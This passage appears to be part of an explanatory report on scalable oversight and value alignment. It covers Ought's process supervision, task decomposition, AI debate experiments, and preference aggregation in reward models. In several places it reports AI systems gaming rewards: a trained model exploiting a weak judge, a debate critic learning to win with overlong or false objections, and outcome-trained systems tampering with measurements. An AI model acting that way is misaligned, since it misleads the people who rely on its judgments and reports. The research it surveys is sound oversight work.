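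Ought was by then fairly critical of its early experiments. Choosing a suitable task had been about as hard as designing the method, and when an experiment failed, it was hard to tell whether the method or the task was at fault. The findings also seemed unlikely to hold in real use. Working on a product gave Ought a definite task and users who would notice bad answers. But Ought admitted that it might learn nothing new about alignment from building a useful feature, and that a larger model might solve the user's problem better than a clever way of splitting it.

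### Supervising the process or the outcome

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the reasoning behind this design. Developers can supervise outcomes, adjusting a system until its results score well without needing to know how it gets them, or they can supervise the process, making sure that each step is sensible. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

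Suppose Ruth asks her assistant whether she should take iron supplements. Developers could train the assistant on outcomes by rewarding it for advice that users rate highly. If they supervised the process instead, the assistant would first ask what benefit she hoped for and how she would decide. It would then look for studies and keep those that covered a similar question and similar people, used a randomised trial and had an acceptable risk of bias. It would summarise the remaining studies, or broaden the question if none remained. People could demonstrate and correct each step separately.

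Ought had two main arguments for supervising the process. First, the outcomes of many important decisions come too late to learn from. Nobody can wait thirty years to see whether a policy had good long-term consequences before training a system to advise on it. Second, a system rewarded for its results may learn to make them look good, perhaps by tampering with measurements or corrupting institutions. As systems become more capable, this may be easier than achieving good results. Ought argued that people may be able to avoid this if they understand what each component does and why.

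Developers, however, have a strong incentive to train systems on outcomes. Ought conceded that they can almost always improve a system's score on any one measure by training all its parts together, after which the parts no longer have clear roles. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way had replaced more structured ones and worked much better. Many systems combine separate steps with training on outcomes. For example, OpenAI's WebGPT divided the work into searching, extracting and summarising, but learned to search in whatever way led to highly rated answers.

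When Ought posted its argument on the forum LessWrong, a commenter suggested that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the desired outcome more carefully than to improve complicated processes. Another reader asked whether the small models inside a system like Elicit could be misaligned. Ought replied that smaller models are less likely to scheme without anyone noticing, and that narrow tasks make it easier to collect feedback and look for failures. It didn't claim that these advantages would remove the risk or the need for some end-to-end training.

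The argument about long-term decisions is strong because people have to judge advice before its results are known. But the process can only be as good as the way it divides the task. Ought called this the fundamental problem, and its own experiments hadn't solved it. In the banned film case, an argument had the required form and judges had approved its steps, but its conclusion was still false.

### Ought and Elicit by 2026

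When Elicit became a separate company in September 2023, Ought's board expected the non-profit to do very little for the next few years. Ought kept a stake in Elicit and said it might resume its activities if the company made enough money. In January 2026, the announcement of the split was still the newest entry in the *Updates* list on Ought's site.

Elicit started with $9 million in funding and, by its own account, more than 200,000 monthly users. In February 2025 it raised another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million and reported over 400,000 monthly users. On its home page, *AI for research & decision-making*, Elicit now claims that more than five million researchers trust it and offers a search of 138 million papers. These figures come from the company, and they measure Elicit's popularity rather than the accuracy of its answers.

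Some of Ought's ideas survive in Elicit. When the company launched automated research reports in 2025, it told users they could understand and edit every intermediate step. A January 2025 post on its blog argued that reinforcement learning could not produce safe intelligence for long-term questions. In December 2025 Elicit added research agents, which are more flexible than its fixed procedure for reviewing papers, and in August 2026 it launched a new version for what it calls high-stakes decisions. *AI-powered research is now multiplayer* (Mohanty and Annamalai, 2026) describes a feature called Skills, which lets researchers write down their own methods for colleagues and the agent to reuse. Ought had also hoped to turn good methods into explicit steps. But workers in its trees were not supposed to need the wider context, whereas Elicit now promotes shared context as an advantage.

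### Known answers

Ought had also planned to try personal questions, but its published results came almost entirely from tasks based on reading passages, programming puzzles and reviews. It chose these partly because someone could establish the right answer, which researchers need in order to count a method's mistakes. Project Euler can check a solution automatically, and an expert who has read a film review can say what is in it. These tasks are also informative because a method that fails on a one-page review is unlikely to do well on a 600-page report.

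The music reviews came closest to a question about values, since the judge had to find out what a reviewer thought of an album. But the reviewer had already formed an opinion and written it down. Ruth may not know yet how large a cut in electricity prices would make up for the loss of her neighbours' homes, so an honest expert would have no text to quote. In these experiments, Ought did not ask judges what they themselves cared about, or compare a tree's answer with what a person concluded after long thought.

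The rule that worked best for the film reviews, where one very low rating could be enough to reject an argument, would also work badly for value questions. If one of Ruth's neighbours gave a very low rating to the claim that the dam's risk of failing is acceptable, the rule would reject that claim whether the neighbour had misunderstood the risk or just cared more about safety than the others.

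## Later tests of decomposition and debate

Ought's groups needed at least an hour or two to split up a question that one person could answer in ten minutes. Language models have removed much of this delay because they can work on many small questions at once. They can also play both experts and the judge in a debate. This has let researchers test decomposition and debate on a much larger scale, though still mostly on questions with known answers.

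### A million steps without a mistake

OpenAI used decomposition to summarise whole books in 2021. A language model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. The task is open-ended, since no book has only one correct summary. Splitting a book this way can also lose information. A remark in chapter 2 may matter only because of something in chapter 30, and the summary of chapter 2 may have left it out.

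*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a task with no such surprises. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg along the way. Only one disk can be moved at a time, and a larger disk can never go on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for one move at a time, giving it only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The system completed the puzzle without error.

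A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would make about a thousand mistakes over that distance. The researchers therefore collected several answers for each move and accepted one only when it was three votes ahead of any other. If each answer is right with probability p, and there is just one likely wrong answer, a lead of k votes produces the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

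Suppose p is 0.99. With a lead of three votes, the system makes a mistake about once in 970,000 moves, so it has a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake. A lead of four votes raises that chance to 99%.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and they mostly were. When the model answered the same 10,000 sample steps twice, it never got the same step wrong both times. But a few positions were unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers also threw away answers that were very long or in the wrong format, which reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

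This puzzle suits decomposition unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model never had to work out how to split the task, which they describe as a separate open question. Given the strategy, each move has one right answer, which depends only on a short list of disk positions.

The dam has none of these features, and voting could make some answers about it worse. If a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three votes will select the right answer only 23% of the time.

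*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes splitting up a disagreement instead of a task. AI systems cooperate to reduce it to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. For the dam, this might leave one dispute about the strength of the rock and another about how much forty years in the same house should count. A geologist can test the rock, but nobody can verify in the same way how much the forty years should count.

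### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate relies on the honest debater to find the weak step in a false argument. Researchers who ran debates between people on physics questions found that a dishonest debater could often prevent this by breaking her false claim into many plausible steps. Her opponent knew as much physics as she did and was sure the conclusion was false, but he couldn't tell which step was wrong. The researchers called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They thought they could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

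Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number has factors without revealing what they are. Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but neither Alice nor Bob knows which, because they would have to find a factor and there is no known fast way to do that. Bob can only guess, and Alice can split whichever range he picks into smaller ones.

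In the earlier example of the flooded homes, Bob won because he could tell which half of the valley Alice had miscounted. Here he can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest opponent could say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct, so the judge can't tell the two cases apart from that claim alone. Checking a few steps doesn't help much. If one of 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks 50 at random will find it 5% of the time.

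A judge can trust an argument if it is short enough to check properly, or if its conclusion would still hold if a few steps were wrong. The same limits apply to amplification, because splitting a question into smaller ones may produce some that no worker can answer.

An honest debater may also have good reasons he can't put into an argument. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may sense that an approach is going wrong before he can say why. Debate works better for knowledge that people reach step by step than for knowledge they have built up from experience, and much of what people know about their own values seems to come from experience.

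### Letting the opponent be unsure

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right, and they repeat the process with that claim. At the end, a person judges a claim small enough to check. Alice gains if Bob's estimate was wrong in the direction she said, and loses by the same measure if it was wrong in the other.

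Suppose Alice splits a false claim into four parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 75% probability of being true. Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low. If the judge checked that part straight away, Alice would have a three in four chance of gaining 0.25 and a one in four chance of losing 0.75, for an average gain of zero. She can expect to gain only if she knows where Bob's estimates are wrong, and in an obfuscated argument she doesn't.

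Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this procedure. First, an estimator can stop a dishonest prover from profiting on average, without needing much more computing power than she has. Second, an honest prover can win against any estimator, but only if two assumptions hold:

- She can answer every question that appears in her own breakdown of the problem.
- The breakdown is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts have only a small effect on the conclusion.

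The number ρ measures stability. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove that majority, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are. Now suppose Ruth would accept the dam only if it met 20 conditions. Then ρ = 20, because if each condition had a 5% chance of failing and no two failed together, one would always fail.

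If every available breakdown is unstable, the procedure rejects the argument even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, and they think people should distrust conclusions that depend very precisely on many imprecise judgments. Even when the argument is stable, the honest prover's guaranteed average payoff is only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels, so it shrinks quickly as levels are added. With ρ = 4 and three levels, it is 1/256. The estimator's work also grows very quickly with the number of parts in each claim, so a claim can be split into only a few.

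In July 2026, a revised version of the proof corrected an error in the main theorem caused by how the earlier version defined stability. The theorem assumes that the person answers the smallest questions correctly. That is reasonable for questions about a range of numbers or a line of code, but people often give different answers when asked the same hard moral question twice.

### When the judge knows less than the debaters

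In early experiments, people judged short debates about a text they couldn't read in full, with no clear improvement in accuracy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test with language models in every role. The test used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and questions about images. Every question had two possible answers, and the researchers knew which was right.

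Researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate gave more accurate judgments than consultancy on every task, but the researchers acknowledge that this is an easy standard to beat. Outperforming a judge who answers without help is harder.

Debate passed that test when the debaters could read an article and the judge could not, although letting the judge read the article worked at least as well. When everyone had the same information, debate helped only a little or not at all. So debate was most clearly useful for giving the judge facts she lacked.

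Kenton and colleagues also tested advisers who could choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, the judge was equally likely to believe the adviser whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at noticing wrong choices, but slightly more doubtful of right ones.

### Judges who begin with a belief

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate could help people whose existing beliefs might bias their judgment. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged factual claims that scientific papers had already settled, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. In each session, a participant gave a first verdict, questioned either two AI debaters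 or a single AI adviser, and then gave a final verdict. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study with 507 people, described in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, and made sure about half the participants started with a false general belief. For example, a participant might believe that supersonic airliners never existed, and then have to judge whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Each person saw only one session.

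| Correct answers, before → after | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues: everyone | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, much of debate's advantage came from keeping people who were already right from changing their minds. When a single adviser argued against a correct first verdict, only 49% of people kept it. Debate clearly beat a single adviser among people with mainstream views, but the difference of 4.7 percentage points among sceptics could have been due to chance. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with language models as judges, so the study doesn't show whether debate helps people with strong views on that subject.

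Participants in the 2026 study began below 50% on questions with two options, so part of their larger improvement only brought them up to the level of guessing. After debate they scored 57.6%, which is 7.6 points above that level. To test whether the lesson carried over, the researchers also asked some participants a final question about a different aspect of the subject. They answered correctly 58.4% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than guessing.

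Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues took the majority vote of small groups of judges, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves brought no further improvement.

Language models were less reliable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also seemed to get worse, though this may have been chance. Carro and colleagues then gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different starting beliefs and had them discuss debates in groups of three. Outnumbered copies gave in 26% of the time when they were right and 18% of the time when they were wrong. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. In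 a tree built from copies of one judge, the majority may therefore win even when it is wrong.

A finding by Elasky and colleagues (2026), cited by Carro and colleagues, may explain some of these differences: debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that already gets 85% of the answers right has less to learn from a debate than a person who gets 41%.

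### A little fact-checking

In 2026, one researcher tested whether it helps to give a judge some way to check the debaters' claims. The debates were about three fictional continents, each described in about a page. Only the debaters could read the description, but the judge could ask a limited number of yes-or-no questions to another model that had read it. The debates covered 106 questions, with answers written in advance by an AI model, and each question was debated three times.

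| Share of debates the dishonest side won | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger judge | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Smaller judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

One or two checks made the larger judge four or five times as likely to choose the wrong side. Twenty checks removed the errors, though this result comes from only 39 debates. The smaller judge also did worse with checks, but the proportional change was smaller.

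The larger judge's new errors came mostly from misleading answers by the fact-checking model. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that someone had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, and the fact-checking model answered no. The judge then counted this against the honest debater, whose main point was true. The design is partly at fault, and a better fact-checker might avoid the problem.

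The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then trusted the rest of his case. Ruth could easily make the same mistake about the dam. If she confirms that the river has flooded four times since 1950, she may be more likely to believe the same speaker's claim that only a dam can prevent a fifth flood.

### Training models by debate

These experiments used debate to help a judge evaluate a finished answer. Irving and colleagues had proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. Training is a harder test of the judge, because a model can learn to earn higher rewards by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking.

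Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve difficult mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as its reward. The judge didn't have the correct answers, but the researchers did, so they could see when its verdicts were too generous. With no opponent, the trained model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, arguing against each solution before the judge decided.

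The critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model directly on the correct answers. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, which was more useful than the higher peak itself because developers who can't check the answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

But the critic could also learn to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limiting criticisms to 150 words or fewer fixed this, but it also prevented the critic from making subtle points properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach critics to mislead the judge unless developers add such limits. They discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solutions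 became more accurate but the critic learned to persuade the judge with false objections. The two results are hard to compare because the model in that experiment had nearly mastered its easier problems before training began.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. In that comparison, debate did best for a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the system, but all four games worked less often as the system became stronger.

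### Questions without a known answer

Kenton and colleagues list subjective value judgments among the tasks for which methods like debate are most needed, because nobody can look up the answer. For the same reason, they had to test debate on subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested it on value questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They collected 300 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, then kept the 145 that four language models answered consistently when the wording changed. The models debated these questions in pairs, and a weaker model judged.

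Without right answers, the researchers couldn't measure accuracy. Instead, they measured how often each side won, whether the order of speaking mattered, and whether the judge kept choosing the same side when the debaters changed. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a clear advantage in almost every pairing. The judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing for it. That could mean the judge was responding to the merits of each position, or that it already favoured one side before the debate began. The researchers suspect that the judge's prior beliefs strongly influenced its choices, but they didn't measure those beliefs.

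Models also argued more persuasively for positions they had favoured before the debate. This may help judges reach the truth on factual questions if the models' beliefs are usually right, but it is more worrying on questions of value. If Ruth listens to two copies of a model that tends to favour economic growth, the case for the dam may sound better than the case against it, and her verdict will partly reflect the model's values instead of her own.

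A test on contested value questions would need a substitute for the known answer, and the best candidate is the same person's considered judgment. Researchers could record people's first opinions about the dam, show them a short debate, and ask for a verdict. The participants would then spend several days with the engineering report, independent experts and their neighbours. If their verdicts after the debate predicted their final conclusions better than their first opinions did, the debate would have brought them closer to their considered judgments. A second group would have to read a balanced briefing instead, since any new information might have the same effect. A third group should study the plans without seeing either, to show how much the debate itself influenced people's final conclusions.

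Some easier checks would catch the worst failures. Ruth's verdict shouldn't depend on which side speaks last or which model argues for the dam. She should still agree with it a few weeks later. The researchers could also include factual questions with known answers in the debate and score those separately, to tell a change in her values from a mistake about the height of the flood.

It would also matter whether Ruth was persuaded for a good reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five collections of correct and flawed solutions in fields such as medicine, mathematics and programming, in which experts marked or described the errors. Researchers can use them to test whether a judge who rejects a solution has found the real mistake or only guessed that there was one. Value arguments have no such answer key, but Ruth could say which point changed her mind. If she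 names a claim about flood levels that turns out to be false, the researchers can correct it and see whether she keeps her verdict.

If debate works mainly when the debaters know more than the judge, it should help most with the factual parts of the decision, because the debaters don't know better than Ruth how much her neighbours' homes matter to her.

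## Combining the estimates of many people

Even if Ruth's assistant knew exactly how much she cares about her neighbours' homes, the town would still have to decide about the dam, and her neighbours don't all agree with her. Chatbot developers have the same problem with millions of users. Any estimate of "human values" combines different people's answers, so somebody has to choose a rule for combining them.

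Developers often make this choice without noticing. The logistic choice model describes one person whose choices are noisy, so when developers use it to fit a single reward model to comparisons from many people, they treat disagreement between people as noise in one person's answers.

### A voting rule nobody chose

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines how a reward model combines answers that depend on hidden context, which is anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's data, such as who answered or which instructions they were following. The paper proves that, given unlimited data in which every pair of options is equally common, a reward model fitted to such answers ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons an option wins against the others.

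Suppose the town can build the dam, build flood walls or do nothing. Sixty percent of residents rank the dam first, flood walls second and doing nothing last. The other 40% rank flood walls first, doing nothing second and the dam last.

| Share of comparisons won | Against the dam | Against flood walls | Against doing nothing | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Flood walls | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
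| Doing nothing | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most residents rank the dam first, so it beats each alternative head to head, but flood walls have the highest Borda count. A reward model fitted to these comparisons scores flood walls 0.31 above the dam. It therefore predicts that 58% of residents would choose flood walls over the dam, when only 40% would.

Flood walls may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks them last. But the result also depends on things that have little to do with what residents want. The dam would win if doing nothing weren't on the list, or if the researchers asked people to compare the dam with flood walls more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

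Residents can also gain by lying. If the dam's supporters claimed they would rather do nothing than build flood walls, the Borda count of flood walls would drop and the dam would win. Just over a third of them would have to lie. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known about this weakness of the Borda count, and that people who rate chatbot answers have the same incentive to lie.

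### How much people care

Rankings also don't show how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off students. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students, so training on users' comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

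The town's rankings also don't show how strongly residents prefer one option to another. Suppose each resident's value for an option is a number from 0 to 1. If the 60% value the dam at 1 and flood walls at 0.9, while the 40% value them at 0 and 1, flood walls are better on average, at 0.94 against 0.60. If the 60% instead value flood walls at 0.1 and the 40% value the dam at 0.9, with the other values unchanged, the dam is better on average, at 0.96 against 0.46. Every resident ranks the options in the same order in both cases.

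Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people always pick the option they value more, no algorithm is guaranteed to rank options by their average value, however many comparisons it is given. Comparisons do give the right order if people's values are spread around the average in much the same way for every option. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because a few students care far more about that one piece of information than anyone cares about the rest. Giving strong feelings more weight is also risky, because the people with the most extreme views would then have the most influence.

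A developer can at least detect the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. They tested it on a dataset of paired answers, some compared for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion applied. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving). Judging each answer by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13% in the better of two versions of the method, with only a small loss of accuracy about helpfulness. This caution makes sense for safety, but on other questions it could let a small group block anything it strongly disliked.

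### What comparisons cost in average welfare

Because people don't always choose the option they value more, how often they choose it gives some information about how much they care. A resident who slightly prefers the dam will sometimes pick flood walls, while one who would lose her home to the dam will almost never pick it.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much welfare a method can still lose. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that the method may achieve only half the best possible average utility. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses according to the logistic model with the same b.

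If each person answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

when there are many options, even if the number of people is unlimited. The formula gives 1.08 for b = 1, 2.53 for b = 5 and about 5 for b = 10.

An example with b = 5 shows where the loss comes from. A fifth of the population values option A at 1 and every other option at 0. Everyone else values A at 0 and every other option at 0.1. The minority chooses A 99% of the time, while the majority chooses against it only 62% of the time, so A wins

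0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 ≈ 50%

of its comparisons. Every other option also wins about half. Option A is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08, but nothing in the comparisons distinguishes it, so a method can only guess. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, yet it moves their choices only about four times as far from an even split.

For large b, ordinary training on human feedback has a distortion of at least about b, twice the lowest that any method can guarantee. Developers also usually limit how far the trained model can move from its starting version, and with this restriction the distortion can grow exponentially with b. In the example that proves this, people mostly compare two answers with a third that the restricted model can hardly ever give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get when people compare answers that the starting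 model normally produces.

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative method, does reach the best guarantee, with or without the restriction. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. But the guarantee covers only the worst case, and other methods may do better in other cases. In the town example, Nash learning would choose the dam, which beats both alternatives 60–40, even if flood walls were worth far more on average.

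Gölz and colleagues point out that their results also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits one set of scores to many users' comparisons of language models. The top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average user than one ranked below it.

### One answer per person, or two

These losses arise partly because each person is asked so little. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) studied what a researcher can learn about a population from one or two answers per person. They assume that everyone has a linear utility function and that everyone's weights have the same total size, so nobody cares more overall than anyone else. They also assume the researcher can find a pair of options to test any trade-off.

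Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average utility. This is consistent with Gölz's result, because the model rules out a minority that cares ten times as much as everyone else. But one comparison per person isn't enough to measure how unequally the benefits are spread.

Suppose half the residents of one town want a bigger reservoir and more spending on schools, and the other half want less of both. In a second town, residents' opinions about the reservoir are unrelated to their opinions about schools. If each resident answers one question, the answers split evenly in both towns, whatever the question is (ignoring ties). But a plan for a bigger reservoir and more spending on schools would please half of the first town completely and the other half not at all. In the second town, half the residents would like one part of the plan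 and dislike the other.

Researchers can tell the towns apart by asking each person two questions, because in the first town a person's two answers are correlated. Ge and colleagues prove that, with enough people, two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of preferences, as does one comparison if people also say whether their preference is strong. Researchers can then look for an option that nobody hates, or a small set of options that includes something for everyone.

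Developers typically discard the record of who gave which answer, so they can't pair up two answers from the same person. Keeping the record would take much less effort than collecting the forty or so comparisons needed to estimate one person's weights. But developers would learn from it only how opinions are distributed in the town, and the assistant would still have to find out which of those opinions are Ruth's.

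### Asking the public

Two AI companies have asked members of the public how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to collect principles for a chatbot from 1,002 American adults. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform for public consultation. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training couldn't fulfil, which left 275 statements.

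Huang and colleagues chose their merging rule openly. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and each statement's score was the share who agreed in one group multiplied by the share who agreed in the other. Suppose one group contains 80% of participants. A statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A statement that everyone in the large group and 60% of the small group support scores 0.60, although 92% of all participants agree with it. The cut-off was about 0.72, so the researchers would have kept only the first statement.

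They then trained two models, one on the public's principles and one on the principles Anthropic was using for Claude. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, it more often reframed the question positively instead of refusing to answer. But the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles. Anthropic has since adopted a much longer constitution, published in 2026.

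OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a more international exercise with about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's written rules, the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The differences mostly involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

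Researchers and a language model separately turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the rules. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or practicality. The public's influence was therefore advisory, and nobody checked the final proposals with the participants. In its March 2026 explanation of the rules, OpenAI still said it was investing in collective alignment.

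An average agreement of 80% can also hide a minority. It could mean that everyone agrees with the rules on 80% of the questions, or that 80% of people always agree and the rest never do. Both companies focused on views that participants shared, which is a reasonable start but leaves the disputed questions to the developer.

### One model for everyone, or several

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object that a single reward model erases minority views. In the written answers they studied, truthfulness was the only value that at least a quarter of people asked for. Some people wanted a model to behave more like a human and others wanted it to behave less like one, so a moderately human-like model may suit neither group. Edelman and colleagues add that comparisons leave out people's reasons, which groups could debate when they disagree, for example about free speech and content moderation.

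One reply is that a system can treat people differently. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a proposal for "personalisation within bounds", in which people adjust a model to their liking within shared rules. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) adapts this idea to groups that can overlap, such as parents and people who work from home. Its method gives different users different mixes of answers, with the same limit on how far each mix can be from a starting mix. It guarantees every group at once the best worst-case distortion that Gölz and colleagues found for a whole population. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the limit allows the system to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

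Brodkey and colleagues tested this with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They gave the method one simulated comparison per person and six overlapping groups, one of which contained everybody. The table shows the distortion for whichever group did worst, averaged over many runs.

| How the system chose coffees | Distortion for the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| By group | 1.08 |
| At random | 1.12 |
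| One mix for everyone, from Nash learning | 1.28 |

The single learned mix raised average welfare compared with random coffee but lowered it for several groups, as critics of averaging would expect. Choosing by group fixed this but was only slightly better than random coffee. The researchers picked the groups by judgment after looking at some of the ratings. The method can't protect a minority that nobody has thought to define, and small groups need more data. Halving the size of the smallest group roughly doubles the number of comparisons needed.

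Giving different people different answers works for coffee and for how formally a chatbot writes, but not for the dam, because the whole town has to live with the same decision. The limits on personalisation also apply to everyone, so developers still need some way of combining people's views to set them.

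## Aiming at the user's intent instead of a full account of values

Developers can put off much of the problem of combining a town's values, which residents may argue about for years, by building an assistant that tries to do what its user wants, asks when it is unsure and accepts correction. Such an assistant can help Ruth with dinner tonight even if its first estimate of her values is fairly poor, because she can correct its errors as they come up. This approach suits mistakes that she notices and can undo, such as a bad dinner. It is less suited to decisions like building a dam, where mistakes can be harder to notice or undo.

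### What intent alignment requires

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what she wants it to do. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, he called this property intent alignment. It concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. Suppose an assistant buys Ruth apples because it thinks she likes them, when she prefers oranges. Christiano would still call it aligned, because it was trying to get her what she wanted. Learning that she prefers oranges would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) sets a stricter standard, under which buying the apples is a failure because agents must behave in accordance with the user's intentions.

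Christiano prefers the narrower definition because he thinks mistakes about what people want are much less urgent than bad motives, and probably need different techniques. An assistant that is trying to help will also try to find out what Ruth wants. It should decide whether to ask about the fruit by considering how much the choice matters to her, how sure it already is of her preference and how much the question would annoy her. It can also misjudge whether to ask, for example by not calling her during a meeting when she would have welcomed the interruption.

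Christiano admits that "trying" and "what she wants" are both imprecise. Developers can't infer a system's motives just from the objective they trained it on, just as evolution selected humans for reproductive success but few people make it their aim in life. The assistant also still has to decide which of Ruth's requests are mistakes, so intent alignment still faces part of the easy goal inference problem. But the assistant can ask Ruth about the task, which makes the problem smaller.

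### Choosing the action she would approve of

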